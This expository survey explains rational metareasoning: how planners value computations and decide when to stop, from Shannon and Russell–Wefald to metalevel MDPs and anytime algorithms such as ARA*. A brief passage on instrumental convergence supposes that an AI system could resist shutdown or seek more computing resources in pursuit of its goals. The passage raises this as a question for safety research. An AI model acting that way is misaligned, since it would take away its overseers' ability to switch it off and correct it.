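# Rational Metareasoning: How Planners Reason About Their Own Computation, and Whether That Amounts to a Model of Themselves

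## Why a planner must choose which computations to run

Rational metareasoning is the theory of how a decision-maker with limited time should choose which calculations to do and when to stop and act. More thought can lead to a better choice, but it takes time and energy, and the opportunity may pass in the meantime. Economists, statisticians and decision analysts worked on this trade-off from the 1950s, and researchers in artificial intelligence gave the theory its present form in the 1980s.

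Most of the theory concerns planners, which are programs that search for a course of action that meets a goal or scores well, whether or not they carry it out. The navigation software in a car is a planner. Given a map and a destination, it looks at the roads that leave the starting point, then at the roads that leave each junction it has reached, and keeps a running total of the distance until it has a good route. The branching record of these choices is a search tree. A chess program builds the same kind of tree, except that every second layer of branches represents the opponent's moves.

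### Why a planner cannot examine everything

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) works through a small example of such a tree. White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, so the tree ends in nine positions. An evaluation function scores each position, mainly by counting pieces (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 1 for a pawn). The program assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White. White's three moves are then worth +1, −7 and −6, and the program plays the move worth +1.

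A program that could carry this procedure through to the end of every possible game would play perfect chess, but the tree is too large. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰ variations. Shannon remarked that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. The full calculation gives about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years. Hsu (2025), in a set of lecture slides titled *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, estimates that hardware has become about 10⁸ times faster since Shannon's day, which still leaves some 10⁹⁸ years. Storing the right move for every position in advance is also impractical, because there are roughly 10⁴³ positions.

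Cutting the search off at a fixed depth still leaves a chess program slow and weak. Shannon calculated that looking three moves ahead for each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at a microsecond each. The program would play weakly because a fixed cut-off can fall in the middle of an exchange of pieces, where counting material is meaningless. Human experts are more selective. Shannon cited an experiment in which the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to analyse positions aloud. In one session, the master examined 16 variations of very unequal length, and 44 positions in all.

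Shannon therefore proposed a program with two functions for selecting what to search. One would test whether a position is quiet enough for the search to stop there. The other would score whether a move is worth exploring, with high marks for checks and captures and a stricter standard as the search went deeper. These are rules about which computations to run, but the programmer fixes them beforehand, and they don't weigh the benefit of a computation against the time it takes. In the same year, Alan Turing saw the same problem in logic, where all the permitted steps are sound but most lead nowhere useful. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, quotes Turing's observation that a logical system permits a great many steps at every stage, and that the choice among them makes "the difference between a brilliant and a footling reasoner".

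### Object level and metalevel

A planner in this position has two jobs. At the object level, it works on the problem itself, for example by expanding a search tree. At the metalevel, it decides which object-level computations to run and when to stop. This metalevel work is called metareasoning. In *Metareasoning*, Cox and Raja add a "ground level" for the outside world in which an agent carries out its plans, and describe the most basic metalevel decision as whether to act now or keep reasoning.

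Computations differ from outside actions in what they change. When a chess program moves its queen, the board changes and the program cannot take the move back. When it examines that move without making it, only its estimates and the time on its clock change. A computation is therefore worth running only for its effect on outside actions. If another minute of search could not change the program's choice of move, that minute would be wasted, however much the program learned about the position.

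Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, used this point to criticize UCT, a widely used method for choosing which moves to simulate in the game of Go. UCT takes its rule from "bandit" problems, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and every trial costs real money. A chess program, by contrast, can lose its queen a thousand times in simulation and use up only processor time, and the time needed to simulate an action usually has nothing to do with how good the action is. Hay and colleagues argued that the bandit rule makes a program too reluctant to look again at moves that currently seem poor. The rule also gives no way to decide when to stop simulating, because bandit methods assume that the trials go on forever.

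Planning and acting are harder to separate when the planner has a body. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, consider a mobile robot that absorbs radiation when it stops to plan in a radioactive area. The robot does best to plan where radiation is low and then drive through the dangerous stretches without stopping. For an underwater vehicle, a current may carry it somewhere else while it plans. Budd and colleagues treat a fixed interval of planning as an event in the world, with a penalty and possible consequences that depend on where the robot is. A robot can also save computation by waiting to plan. If it cannot open doors, for example, it can go to see whether a door is open before planning routes through it.

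Metareasoning takes time too, which is a serious difficulty for the approach. Russell and Subramanian (1995) point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that the metalevel problem is often harder than the problem it is meant to help with. In the formulation that Budd and colleagues use, the metalevel problem is bigger than the original because a complete description of it has to combine every state of the world with every internal state of the planner. There is also a threat of regress, since a planner that deliberates about how long to deliberate might next have to decide how long to spend on that. Working systems avoid these problems by making the metalevel crude and quick to run, using a simple rule or a policy that the designers trained in advance.

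### From Simon to Russell and Wefald

In classical decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theory assumes that finding this action takes no time or effort. Herbert Simon objected in 1955 that real decision-makers have limited powers of thought, and that a theory of their behaviour should take these limits into account. He called this bounded rationality. The designs he studied mostly "satisfice", which means they search until they find an option that meets a preset standard and then take it. For example, a person selling a house satisfices by accepting the first offer above a certain figure.

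A satisficing planner stops when it finds an option that meets a set standard, but that standard still has to be chosen. Russell and Subramanian credit Simon's work with describing how various real agents and organisations behave, but find in it no general method for designing good ones. Horvitz (1990), in *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, criticises later work more harshly, arguing that systems built in the name of bounded rationality could fall far short of the utility they might have achieved, and that in medicine the patients would suffer as a result.

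Ronald Howard took a more exact approach in 1966, when he worked out how much a decision-maker should pay to learn a fact before choosing. This depends on how much the fact is expected to improve the choice, so a test drilling is worth nothing to an oil company that would drill the well whatever the test showed. Matheson (1968), in *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation*, applied the idea to calculation. An analyst first sets out the main decision in rough form, then compares several ways of analysing it in more detail to find the most economic.

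This step was larger than it may look, because a test drilling provides new information about the world, whereas a calculation only works out what the decision-maker's existing information already implies. Calculation therefore has this kind of value only for a reasoner with limited powers, which can be uncertain about the result before calculating it.

According to Hay and colleagues, the statistician I. J. Good independently reached the same idea in 1968 and proposed using it to control search in chess. In 1971 Good named the general principle "Type II" rationality, to distinguish it from the classical "Type I". Russell and Subramanian quote the definition of Type II as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Good's procedure for chess was simple enough to be nearly practical, but Russell and Subramanian judge it far from optimal.

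Artificial intelligence researchers took up the subject in the 1980s, partly because delay does harm in some applications. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, describes a program that monitors a patient in intensive care. The program must estimate the probability that the patient has a certain condition, because the treatment is costly. It uses a form of random simulation, which gives a more precise estimate the longer it runs. But the patient is struggling to breathe, and a physician has told the program in advance how quickly an answer loses value with delay. When the program weighs the added precision against this loss, the net value of its answer rises at first, peaks and then declines. The program should stop at the peak, even though running longer would make the estimate more precise.

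If the patient's oxygen level becomes critical, delay does more harm, so the peak comes earlier and the program does better to switch to a cruder method that makes faster progress at the start. Horvitz drew these curves by hand to illustrate the logic, so they are not evidence that the approach works on a ward. However, Horvitz's 1990 dissertation reported a working program called Protos, which ran this kind of analysis on medical decision problems. Protos kept an upper and a lower bound on the probability of a disease and narrowed the gap as it computed. It could recommend treatment while the threshold for treating still lay between the bounds, if it calculated that further narrowing was not worth the wait.

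Methods like these need algorithms that can return an answer whenever time runs out. In 1988, Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy named these anytime algorithms, which a user can interrupt for an answer that is expected to be better the longer the algorithm has run. Horvitz called the same property flexibility. To decide when to interrupt, the metalevel needs a performance profile, a description of how an algorithm's expected answer quality grows with computing time.

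Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then applied this reasoning to single steps of a search. In papers from 1988 onwards, and in the book *Do the Right Thing* (1991), they treated the metalevel as a series of decisions. For each computation, the planner uses an explicit model of what it might reveal to estimate whether the result would be worth the time it would take. They tested this on the board game Othello, and Hay and colleagues call the results encouraging. By 1991 Russell and Wefald were also using the term "bounded optimality" to describe a program that does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environment.

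### Whether such a planner models itself

Every such system contains some information about its own workings. Protos could estimate how much further inference would narrow the bounds. The metalevel in Budd and colleagues' work receives facts such as the size of the planner's search tree, and learns from experience what further planning tends to achieve. Horvitz called such information "autoepistemic", meaning it concerns the system's own problem solving rather than the patient or the disease.

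Researchers disagree about how much of a self-model a planner has when it reasons about its own computation. Cox and Raja hold that a successful agent needs a metalevel model of itself that covers its physical and mental capacities and its relations to other agents. Their example is a robot footballer that notices it is good at planning but getting worse at passing, and so aspires to become a coach. Russell and Wefald's view is much more modest. According to Furcy's (1999) summary of the relevant chapter of their book, metalevel knowledge is knowledge of how the object-level procedure operates, not a separate kind of knowledge. On this account, a planner's forecast of its running time is knowledge about an algorithm, and the forecast need not identify that algorithm as the planner's own.

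The dispute bears on safety because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that advanced AI systems with very different goals would find the same means useful, such as resources and continued operation. A system can hardly pursue a goal after someone switches it off, so almost any goal would seem to give it a reason to avoid shutdown, provided it represents itself as something people can switch off.

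A forecast of running time seems far from that. A planner could make one from a table of past runs without representing the machine it runs on, let alone the people who control the power supply. But a planner that estimates the value of further computation already has part of what it would need to estimate the value of a faster processor or another hour of operation. Is a planner that predicts how long its search will take modelling itself in a sense that matters for safety?

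## The value of a computation and the decision to stop

How a planner uses knowledge about its own computation determines what it needs to know. In Russell and Wefald's theory, the planner uses this knowledge to assign a value to each computation it could run next, and it stops computing and acts when no value is positive.

### From the current best action to the value of a computation

At any moment the planner has a current best action α, which it would take if it had to act at once. A computation S matters only for its effect on action, so Russell and Wefald begin by comparing the action the planner would take after S with α taken now. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, illustrate the comparison with a chief executive who intends to cut spending but could first run a week-long simulation. If the simulation leads the executive to close factories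 instead, its value is the utility of closing them in a week minus the utility of cutting spending today.

That figure mixes the benefit of a better choice with the harm done by the delay. To separate them, Russell and Wefald assume that waiting costs the same whichever action the planner finally takes, and that the cost depends only on how long the computation lasts. Write α_S for the action that the planner prefers after S, U for the utility of an action taken immediately, and TC for the cost of the time. The value of the computation is then

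V(S) = U(α_S) − U(α) − TC(length of S)

The planner cannot calculate this directly, because it does not know the utilities. It has only estimates of them, and the purpose of S is to revise the estimates. What it can have in advance is a probability for each way they might change, based on statistics from similar computations in the past. If û₁, …, ûₙ are the revised estimates for the n available actions, and û_α is the revised estimate for the current best action, the expected value of the computation is

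E[V(S)] = E[max(û₁, …, ûₙ)] − E[û_α] − TC(length of S)

The term subtracted is the revised estimate for α, not the current one, because the planner would have taken α anyway and so gains nothing by merely finding out that α is better than it seemed.

The formula becomes simpler when a computation bears on only one action. Let a be the present estimate for α, and let x be the revised estimate for some rival. If x comes out above a, the planner switches and gains x − a. Otherwise it gains nothing. Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, writes the expected gain as

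∫ₐ^∞ (x − a) p(x) dx

where p(x) is the probability density of the revised estimate.

Suppose that a car's navigation program estimates 40 minutes for its preferred route and, more roughly, 43 minutes for an alternative. A closer look at the alternative would lower its estimate to 33 minutes with probability 1/4, raise it to 53 with probability 1/4, and otherwise leave it at 43. Only the drop to 33 would change the program's choice. It would save 7 minutes, so the expected gain is 7 × 1/4 = 1.75 minutes. If the driver has to wait ten seconds for the result, the net value of the computation is about 1.6 minutes. But if the estimate could move by only two minutes either way, the alternative would still be slower, and the program should not spend any time on it.

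Examining the favoured route more closely can also help, but only if its estimated time goes up. If the estimate rises to 46 minutes, the driver will switch to the 43-minute route and save 3 minutes. If the chance of that is 1/4, the expected gain is 0.75 minutes. The program should therefore examine the 43-minute route first. Russell and Wefald's general rule is to keep running the computation with the highest expected value until none has a positive expected value, and then to take the action that looks best.

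Leaving aside the time it takes, a computation never has a negative expected gain. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves this by noting that the planner can always ignore the result and choose as it would have before, so the result cannot make its choice worse on average. This can seem puzzling, because computation does not raise or lower any well-calibrated estimate on average. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) explains that the gain depends on the highest of the planner's estimates, and the average of the highest rises as the planner resolves its uncertainty.

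The value of a computation differs from the amount of information it provides. If two routes differ by one second and the planner considers each equally likely to be faster, finding out which is faster would provide one bit of information but save only half a second on average. Tuisov proves that the two measures agree when the planner's task is to state probabilities and it is scored logarithmically. When the task is to choose an action, a planner that always picks the most informative computation can end up with one whose value is an arbitrarily small fraction of the best available.

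To use the formula, the planner needs information about its own workings, specifically how much each computation is likely to change its estimates and how long the computation takes. For Othello, Russell and Wefald's program took the likely changes from statistics gathered in that game. Neither kind of information requires a representation of the machine itself.

### What the simplifications lose

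The derivation so far covers what Russell and Wefald call a complete computation, one that the planner follows immediately with an action. Most computations are partial. They change the planner's internal state, and their value depends on what the planner computes next. To value a partial computation exactly, the planner would have to consider every sequence of computations that might follow, weight each by its probability, and work out which action it would lead to. This is infeasible in practice because the sequences can be arbitrarily long.

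Russell and Wefald therefore made the metalevel "meta-greedy", meaning that it compares individual computations rather than sequences of them and picks the one with the highest apparent benefit. This alone need not lose much if the planner's estimate of the benefit includes the value of what the computation would make worth doing later. Their single-step assumption excludes that value, because it treats every computation as if the planner would act immediately afterwards.

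The single-step assumption can lose value when two results matter only together. Suppose a valley route takes 40 minutes, while a mountain route takes 30 if both a tunnel and a bridge are open and 70 otherwise. The tunnel and the bridge are each open with probability 1/2, independently of each other. The mountain route's expected time is then 60 minutes. Learning that the tunnel is open would lower this to 50, which is still slower than the valley route, and the same is true of the bridge. A planner that makes the single-step assumption therefore gives each check a value of zero and runs neither, even though running both would have a 1/4 chance of saving ten minutes.

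Russell and Wefald themselves call the assumption "untenable in general" in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), although an Othello program that relied on it beat a standard search. Frank writes in *Rational partial state-graph search* that the assumption kept the program from searching beyond the point where expanding a single further position could change the move. Eric Baum and Warren Smith later dropped the assumption when they defined the value of expanding a position, which let the search tree grow past that point.

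Another simplification, subtree independence, assumes that each computation changes the estimate for only one action. The planner can then compare a single revised estimate with a fixed number, as in the integral above. The assumption fails whenever actions share a part. If four of the six routes across a city use the same bridge, learning that the bridge is closed changes four estimates, and a planner that counts only one of those changes undervalues checking the bridge.

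*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) objects to treating each first move as having a fixed expected reward that the planner gradually uncovers, because the reward depends on how the planner will choose later. Sezener and Dayan illustrate this with two rooms, one containing two boxes of money and the other five. A visitor chooses a room and may then open one box. The rooms are equally good if the visitor must choose a box without looking inside. If the visitor may look inside the boxes after choosing a room, the room with five is better, because the best of five boxes is likely to hold more than the best of two. With amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of two averages 2/3 and the best of five averages 5/6. A first move that leaves more to think about later can therefore be worth more than its current estimate.

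The size of a single computation also affects how much work a planner can skip. In their early programs, Russell and Wefald treated expanding a position, with all the replies to it, as one step. Russell points out that this gives up savings that ordinary chess and Othello programs make. If a planner's current best move is worth 0.35 and it finds a reply that reduces a rival move's value to 0.3, it can ignore the remaining replies to that move. The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the planner, so the remaining replies can only lower the rival move's value further. A planner that expands whole positions evaluates all the replies before it can notice this. Russell proposes valuing each reply separately, using a probability distribution for the worst reply among those the planner has not yet examined.

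The assumption about time can fail too. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, consider whether to put a patient who may be in respiratory failure on a mechanical ventilator. In their model, delay reduces the ventilator's benefit if the patient is in failure and does no harm otherwise. The harm from further thinking therefore depends on whether the patient is in failure, which is what the program is trying to establish. Delay also changes how probable failure must be for treatment to be worthwhile. A single time penalty that applies equally to every action cannot represent these effects.

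### Stopping as one of the planner's choices

Hay and colleagues gave up the single-step assumption, at least in the theory, by treating the metalevel as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of choices with uncertain results. Its state is the list of results the planner has obtained so far, which is empty at the start. In each state the planner can either run an available computation or stop. Each computation subtracts c from the planner's total reward and adds a result to the list, and the probability of each possible result depends on the results already there. When it stops, the planner takes the option with the highest estimated utility and receives that estimate as its reward.

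A metalevel policy is a rule that picks a computation or stops in each state. If N is the number of computations that it ends up running, its value is the expected estimate of the chosen option minus c times the expected value of N. For the optimal policy, the value V of a state s satisfies the equation

V(s) = max{ maxᵢ μᵢ(s), max over computations of (−c + E[V(s′)]) }

Here μᵢ(s) is the estimated utility of option i, and s′ is the state after the computation. The first term is the value of stopping, and the second is the value of running the best computation and then continuing optimally, which may mean stopping right after that computation.

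The myopic policy uses the same comparison but replaces V(s′) with the value of stopping in s′, so it chooses as if the planner could run at most one more computation. Tuisov distinguishes between the myopic value of a computation and its dynamic value, which includes the value of any useful computations the planner could run afterwards. The optimal policy stops exactly when no available computation has a positive dynamic value.

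Because the state is the whole list of results, the scheme no longer has to assume that subtrees are independent. One result may bear on several options, and an early result may make new computations possible. The scheme can also handle a fixed compute budget if the state includes the amount that remains. Tuisov extends it to searches that must prove their answer is the best possible, where the planner may stop only once it has a proof. Ranking computations by value divided by cost is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it is not optimal in general.

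### A worked example

Suppose a planner can choose between an option known to be worth 0.5 and a rival that is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The planner initially treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for the rival. It can simulate the rival any number of times, but each simulation subtracts c from its payoff. After s successes and f failures, its estimate of the success rate is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

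The estimate starts at 1/2, so the planner expects 1/2 from either option. The first simulation succeeds with probability 1/2. If it succeeds, the estimate rises to 2/3 and the planner would take the rival. If it fails, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the planner would take the known option, still worth 1/2. The expected value of the choice after one simulation is therefore ½ × ⅔ + ½ × ½ = 7/12, which is 1/12 more than before. The myopic policy runs the simulation only if c is below 1/12 (about 0.083).

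After the first simulation, the myopic policy always stops, however little compute the simulations take. Suppose the first simulation failed, lowering the rival's estimate to 1/3. A success on the second would only bring the estimate back to 1/2, level with the known option, and another failure would lower it further. Neither result would make the rival the better choice, so the myopic value of the second simulation is zero.

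Two more simulations could change the choice, though, because two successes would raise the estimate to 3/5. This has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 and would bring an improvement of 0.1, so the expected gain is 1/60, or about 0.0167. The planner runs the second simulation only if the first succeeds, so the expected deduction for computation is 4c/3. At c = 0.01 this is about 0.0133, which is less than the expected gain, so the planner should continue.

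With c = 0.01, solving the equation backwards from the longest sequences worth considering gives the following policy. Successes and failures are interchangeable in this example, so each row covers both cases.

| Results so far | Estimate for the rival | Myopic policy | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | Simulate | Simulate |
| 1 result | 2/3 or 1/3 | Stop | Simulate |
| 2 alike | 3/4 or 1/4 | Stop | Stop |
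| 1 of each | 1/2 | Simulate | Simulate |
| 2 against 1 | 3/5 or 2/5 | Stop | Simulate |
| 3 against 1 | 2/3 or 1/3 | Stop | Stop |
| 2 of each | 1/2 | Simulate | Simulate |
| 3 against 2 | 4/7 or 3/7 | Stop | Stop |

The optimal policy runs 2.8 simulations on average and never more than five. After subtracting c for each simulation, its expected value is 0.577, compared with 0.573 for the myopic policy. The difference is small because the first simulation provides most of the gain available at this value of c, but it grows as c falls. If the success rate were known exactly, the expected value would be 0.625, a gain of 0.125. The optimal policy's gain approaches 0.125 as c falls, but the myopic policy's gain never exceeds 0.083.

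Hay and colleagues proved an upper limit on the number of simulations in such cases that can be calculated without solving for the optimal policy. Let λ be the value of the known option. After n simulations, one more can raise the expected value of the choice by at most λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3). The gain is largest when the two options look equally good, and its bound shrinks as n grows because each new result moves the estimate less. Once the bound has fallen to c, the myopic policy stops whatever the results have been, and it would also stop in every state the planner could still reach, so the optimal policy must stop too. The optimal policy therefore runs at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations. With λ = 0.5, that is 22 at c = 0.01 and 247 at c = 0.001. As the table shows, the true maximum can be far lower.

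### General results about stopping

The limit just given applies to one kind of problem, but Hay and colleagues proved that, for all kinds, the expected number of computations under the optimal policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. The value of perfect information is how much the planner would gain if it learned the utility of every option before choosing. Horvitz and colleagues defined a similar quantity, the expected value of perfect computation, for a program that calculates a probability. It is how much the program would gain if it could finish its calculation instantly.

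The limit holds because computation cannot improve the choice by more than perfect information would. A policy that on average lost more utility to computation than perfect information is worth would do worse than stopping at once. In the worked example, learning the success rate is worth 0.125, so the planner runs at most 12.5 simulations on average at c = 0.01 and 125 at c = 0.001.

Hay and colleagues also proved that the myopic policy may stop computing too early but never too late. If it runs a computation in a given state, the optimal policy would also run one there, though perhaps a different one.

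*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) states that the myopic policy is optimal when returns diminish, meaning that each computation improves the decision less than the one before. The worked example breaks this condition slightly, because a fixed batch of one or two simulations gains 1/12 and a batch of three gains 1/10, so only the third simulation improves on the first. The paper describes a case where this could be serious, in which an emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. Failing to evacuate a city that is then hit is very harmful, and one simulation may not be enough to show that a city is safe to leave alone, while two or more might be.

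They also examined how the true value of a computation depends on its cost. That value lies between the myopic value and the value of perfect information, so they fitted it as a weighted sum of the two, minus a multiple of the cost. The task was to predict which of two outcomes would occur, using up to 29 noisy pieces of evidence. When each piece cost 0.001, the value of perfect information had a weight of 0.76 and the myopic value a weight of 0.46. At a cost of 0.1, the myopic value alone explained the true value. The myopic policy therefore works well when the cost limits a planner to one or two computations, but poorly when the cost is low.

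Hay and colleagues proposed a compromise called the blinkered policy. For each option, it finds the best plan for any number of computations, assuming that all of them must be about that option. It misses gains that depend on studying two options together, but it does at least as well as the myopic policy and is practical when computations about different options are independent. In tests with 25 options of unknown success rate, it clearly outperformed the other rules they tried. The myopic policy stopped improving as the penalty for each computation fell, because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change the choice.

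An optimal planner may have no fixed maximum on its computation, even though no decision is worth an unlimited amount of thought. Hay and colleagues found a simple example. The known option is again worth 0.5, but the rival's success rate is now either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Each success doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each failure halves them, so only the difference between successes and failures matters. When the penalty for each simulation is small enough, the optimal policy keeps simulating as long as the difference is −1, 0 or 1.

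If the difference is zero, the next two simulations return it to zero with probability 4/9. (Hay and colleagues give 1/3, but the argument does not depend on the figure.) The planner is then back where it began, and the computation it has already used does not affect whether it should continue. A run of 20 simulations without a decision has a probability of about 3 in 10,000, and a run of any length is possible. The planner can therefore use more computation than the decision was ever worth, even though its policy is optimal. This could not happen if the success rate were uniformly distributed, because each new result would then count for less than the last. Here, a success after a thousand balanced results shifts the odds as much as a success on the first simulation. The optimal policy still stops eventually with probability one.

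An index rule scores each option using only what the planner knows about that option, then examines the option with the highest score. John Gittins proved in the 1970s that such a rule is optimal in an important class of bandit problems, but Hay and colleagues showed that no index rule is optimal for metalevel problems in general. In their example, option A is worth either −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, option B is worth either 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and a third option has a known worth. The planner can find out the exact worth of A or B at a loss of 0.2.

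If the known option is worth 0, the planner should examine A first, which gives an expected value of 1.05 after costs, compared with 1.01 for starting with B and 1 for stopping. If the known option is worth 1, starting with B gives 1.20 and starting with A gives 1.14. The better order reverses even though A and B are unchanged, because the planner can now fall back on the known option if B turns out to be bad, which makes examining B more worthwhile. The value of a computation therefore depends on the planner's other options, which a score for each option in isolation leaves out.

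### Why bandit rules solve a different problem

UCB1, the rule that UCT applies at each level of a search tree, scores every option separately and tries the one with the highest score. Sezener and Dayan give the form that UCT uses as

average result of the option + k √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the total number of trials at that point in the tree, n is the number of trials of this option, and k is a constant that the programmer sets. The square root is a bonus for options that the program has tried less often. It grows slowly as trials of other options accumulate and shrinks with each trial of the option itself.

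This suits a gambler, who wants low cumulative regret, the total shortfall from not playing the best machine every time. A planner loses no winnings in simulated trials, so its goal is instead low simple regret, the shortfall in the one action it finally takes. Callaway and colleagues describe the planner's task as a bandit problem in which only the last pull counts.

In the worked example, the planner learns nothing by simulating the option already known to be worth 0.5. The value of that computation is zero, so any time it takes is wasted. UCB1 would still simulate the known option whenever that option had the highest score, and if the rival turned out to be poor, it would eventually spend most of its trials on the known option. That would be right for a gambler, since the known machine would pay best.

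The theory covers some bandit problems, depending on their goal. Tuisov includes "pure exploration" problems, in which payoffs during the trials serve only as information and utility depends on the final recommendation alone. Cumulative-regret problems remain outside the theory because each payoff is part of the utility.

The mismatch has a measurable effect. Hay and colleagues compared UCB1 with rules based on the value of information on problems with 25 options and fixed budgets of 200 to 2,000 samples. UCB1 was considerably worse throughout. Its lack of a stopping rule cannot explain this, because the budgets were fixed. In a separate test, UCB1 still chose its samples poorly even with a good stopping rule.

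The case against bandit rules is weaker further down the search tree. The planner has to pick one move at the top, while simulations lower down estimate how good a position is, to inform that choice. Hay and colleagues had no better method for these lower positions, and their Go program used the value of information at the top and UCT everywhere else. Sezener and Dayan try to extend the value of computation to later moves with their dynamic values. In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay instead used UCT as the starting point for a metalevel policy that the program then improved by learning.

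### Why the demand for computation is finite

Because the expected number of computations is limited, a planner of this kind computes for only a finite time. This result depends on the assumptions about cost and utility in the problem's definition.

The limit exists only if the cost c is positive, and it rises tenfold each time c falls by a factor of ten. When c is zero, the planner never has a reason to stop, because the expected gain from a computation, before subtracting c, is never negative. Its total expected gain is still limited. In the worked example, no number of simulations could add more than 0.125 to the expected value of the choice, so the planner would never give up more than that for unlimited simulations.

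The theorem also requires utility to be bounded. Hay and colleagues place all utilities between 0 and 1, so perfect information is worth at most 1 and the expected number of computations is at most 1/c. This limit depends on the size of the utilities relative to c. If every utility were a thousand times larger and c stayed the same, the planner would behave as if c were a thousand times smaller. If utility had no upper bound, perfect information could be infinitely valuable, and the theorem would no longer guarantee a finite limit.

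Finally, the planner must be unable to change c. Hay and colleagues describe the fixed cost as a simplification, and their decision process allows only computing and stopping. Tuisov's definition likewise excludes any internal action that alters the outside world. Such a planner cannot rent a faster processor or postpone a deadline, however much it would gain, because the model contains no such action. The small amount of computation it uses is therefore no evidence of how a planner would behave if it could obtain more.

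## Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

A planner that estimates the value of each computation needs a separate forecast for each one. An anytime algorithm instead keeps improving a complete answer, so the main metalevel decision is when to stop.

### A route planner that improves its answer

Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun (2003) built an anytime algorithm, Anytime Repairing A* (ARA*), on top of A*, a standard method for finding the shortest path. A* expands one place at a time, which means looking at its neighbours and updating the length of the shortest path found to each. It keeps a list of places it has reached but not yet expanded. For each place s it stores g(s), the length of the shortest path found so far from the start, and h(s), an estimate of the remaining length that is never too high. On a road map, h(s) could be the straight-line distance to the destination. A* always expands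 the place with the lowest g(s) + h(s) next. When the goal has the lowest total, the path found to it is the shortest possible.

A* is slow because it has to rule out every place that might lie on a shorter path. ARA* begins by multiplying the estimate h(s) by a factor ε greater than 1, so it ranks places by g(s) + εh(s). This favours places that look close to the goal, so the search usually reaches the goal after far fewer expansions. This path is at most ε times as long as the shortest one. ARA* then lowers ε in steps, searching again each time, until ε is 1 and the path is optimal.

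Starting each search from scratch would waste most of the earlier work. ARA* keeps its g values from one search to the next and expands a place again only if it has since found a shorter path to it. On a small grid, with ε set to 2.5, 1.5 and then 1, its three searches expanded 13, 1 and 9 cells, for a total of 23. Three separate A* searches with the same settings expanded a total of 48.

Likhachev and his co-authors tested ARA* on an outdoor rover whose planner had to consider position, direction and speed, with more than 20 million possible states. Finding the optimal plan took 11.2 seconds. ARA* found a somewhat worse plan in 0.56 seconds, so the rover could set off and improve the plan as it drove. Within 25 seconds of receiving its destination, it was well along the route with an optimal plan, while a rover that waited for the optimal plan before moving was still near the start.

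Producing usable plans early added little to the total search time. On a simulated robot arm, an ordinary A* search took about 5.3 minutes to find the optimal movement, and ARA* took about 5.5 minutes to reach a provably optimal one. Reusing work from earlier searches can also save a lot of time. On a harder version of the arm problem, ARA* guaranteed a plan within 4.5 times the optimal cost after 11.7 seconds, while a series of separate A* searches needed 27.4 minutes.

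Being interruptible is a weak requirement by itself. *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)* (2025), a paper on detecting objects in images, points out that a program can meet it trivially by returning a default answer until it finishes. An anytime algorithm should therefore be judged by how good its answer is at each moment before it finishes.

### Performance profiles and how to measure them

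The simplest performance profile gives the expected quality of the answer for each running time. Suppose that quality runs from 0 for a worthless answer to 1 for the best possible, and that an algorithm's expected quality after t seconds is

q(t) = 1 − exp(−t/10)

Solution quality reaches 0.39 after 5 seconds, 0.63 after 10 and 0.86 after 20. Each second closes about a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, so each adds less than the one before.

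An average doesn't show how much individual runs differ, so *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) uses a probabilistic performance profile, Pr(q | t), the probability of each level of quality after time t. It also defines a dynamic performance profile, Pr(qⱼ | qᵢ, Δt), the probability that an answer of quality qᵢ will have quality qⱼ if the algorithm continues for a further Δt. For example, an answer of quality 0.6 might have a 20% chance of staying there over the next five seconds, a 50% chance of reaching 0.7 and a 30% chance of reaching 0.8. The forecast assumes that only the present quality matters, not how long the algorithm took to reach it.

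To measure a profile, designers run the algorithm on many sample problems, record the quality at regular intervals and count how often it reaches each level, usually storing the result as a table. *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, 2018) reports that this often requires solving more than a thousand problems to completion, which can take days or weeks if the problems are complex. If the problems are too hard to solve to completion, designers may be unable to build the profile.

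Quality can also be hard to define. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, a tour of length 260 is excellent if the shortest possible tour is 250 and poor if the shortest is 100. Researchers therefore often compare the tour with the optimum. They can do this for sample problems they have already solved, but a program in the middle of a run doesn't know the optimum and may have to use a bound on how far its solution is from optimal. ARA* can calculate such a bound by dividing the cost of its current path by a lower limit on the cost of any path, and it reports the smaller of this ratio and ε.

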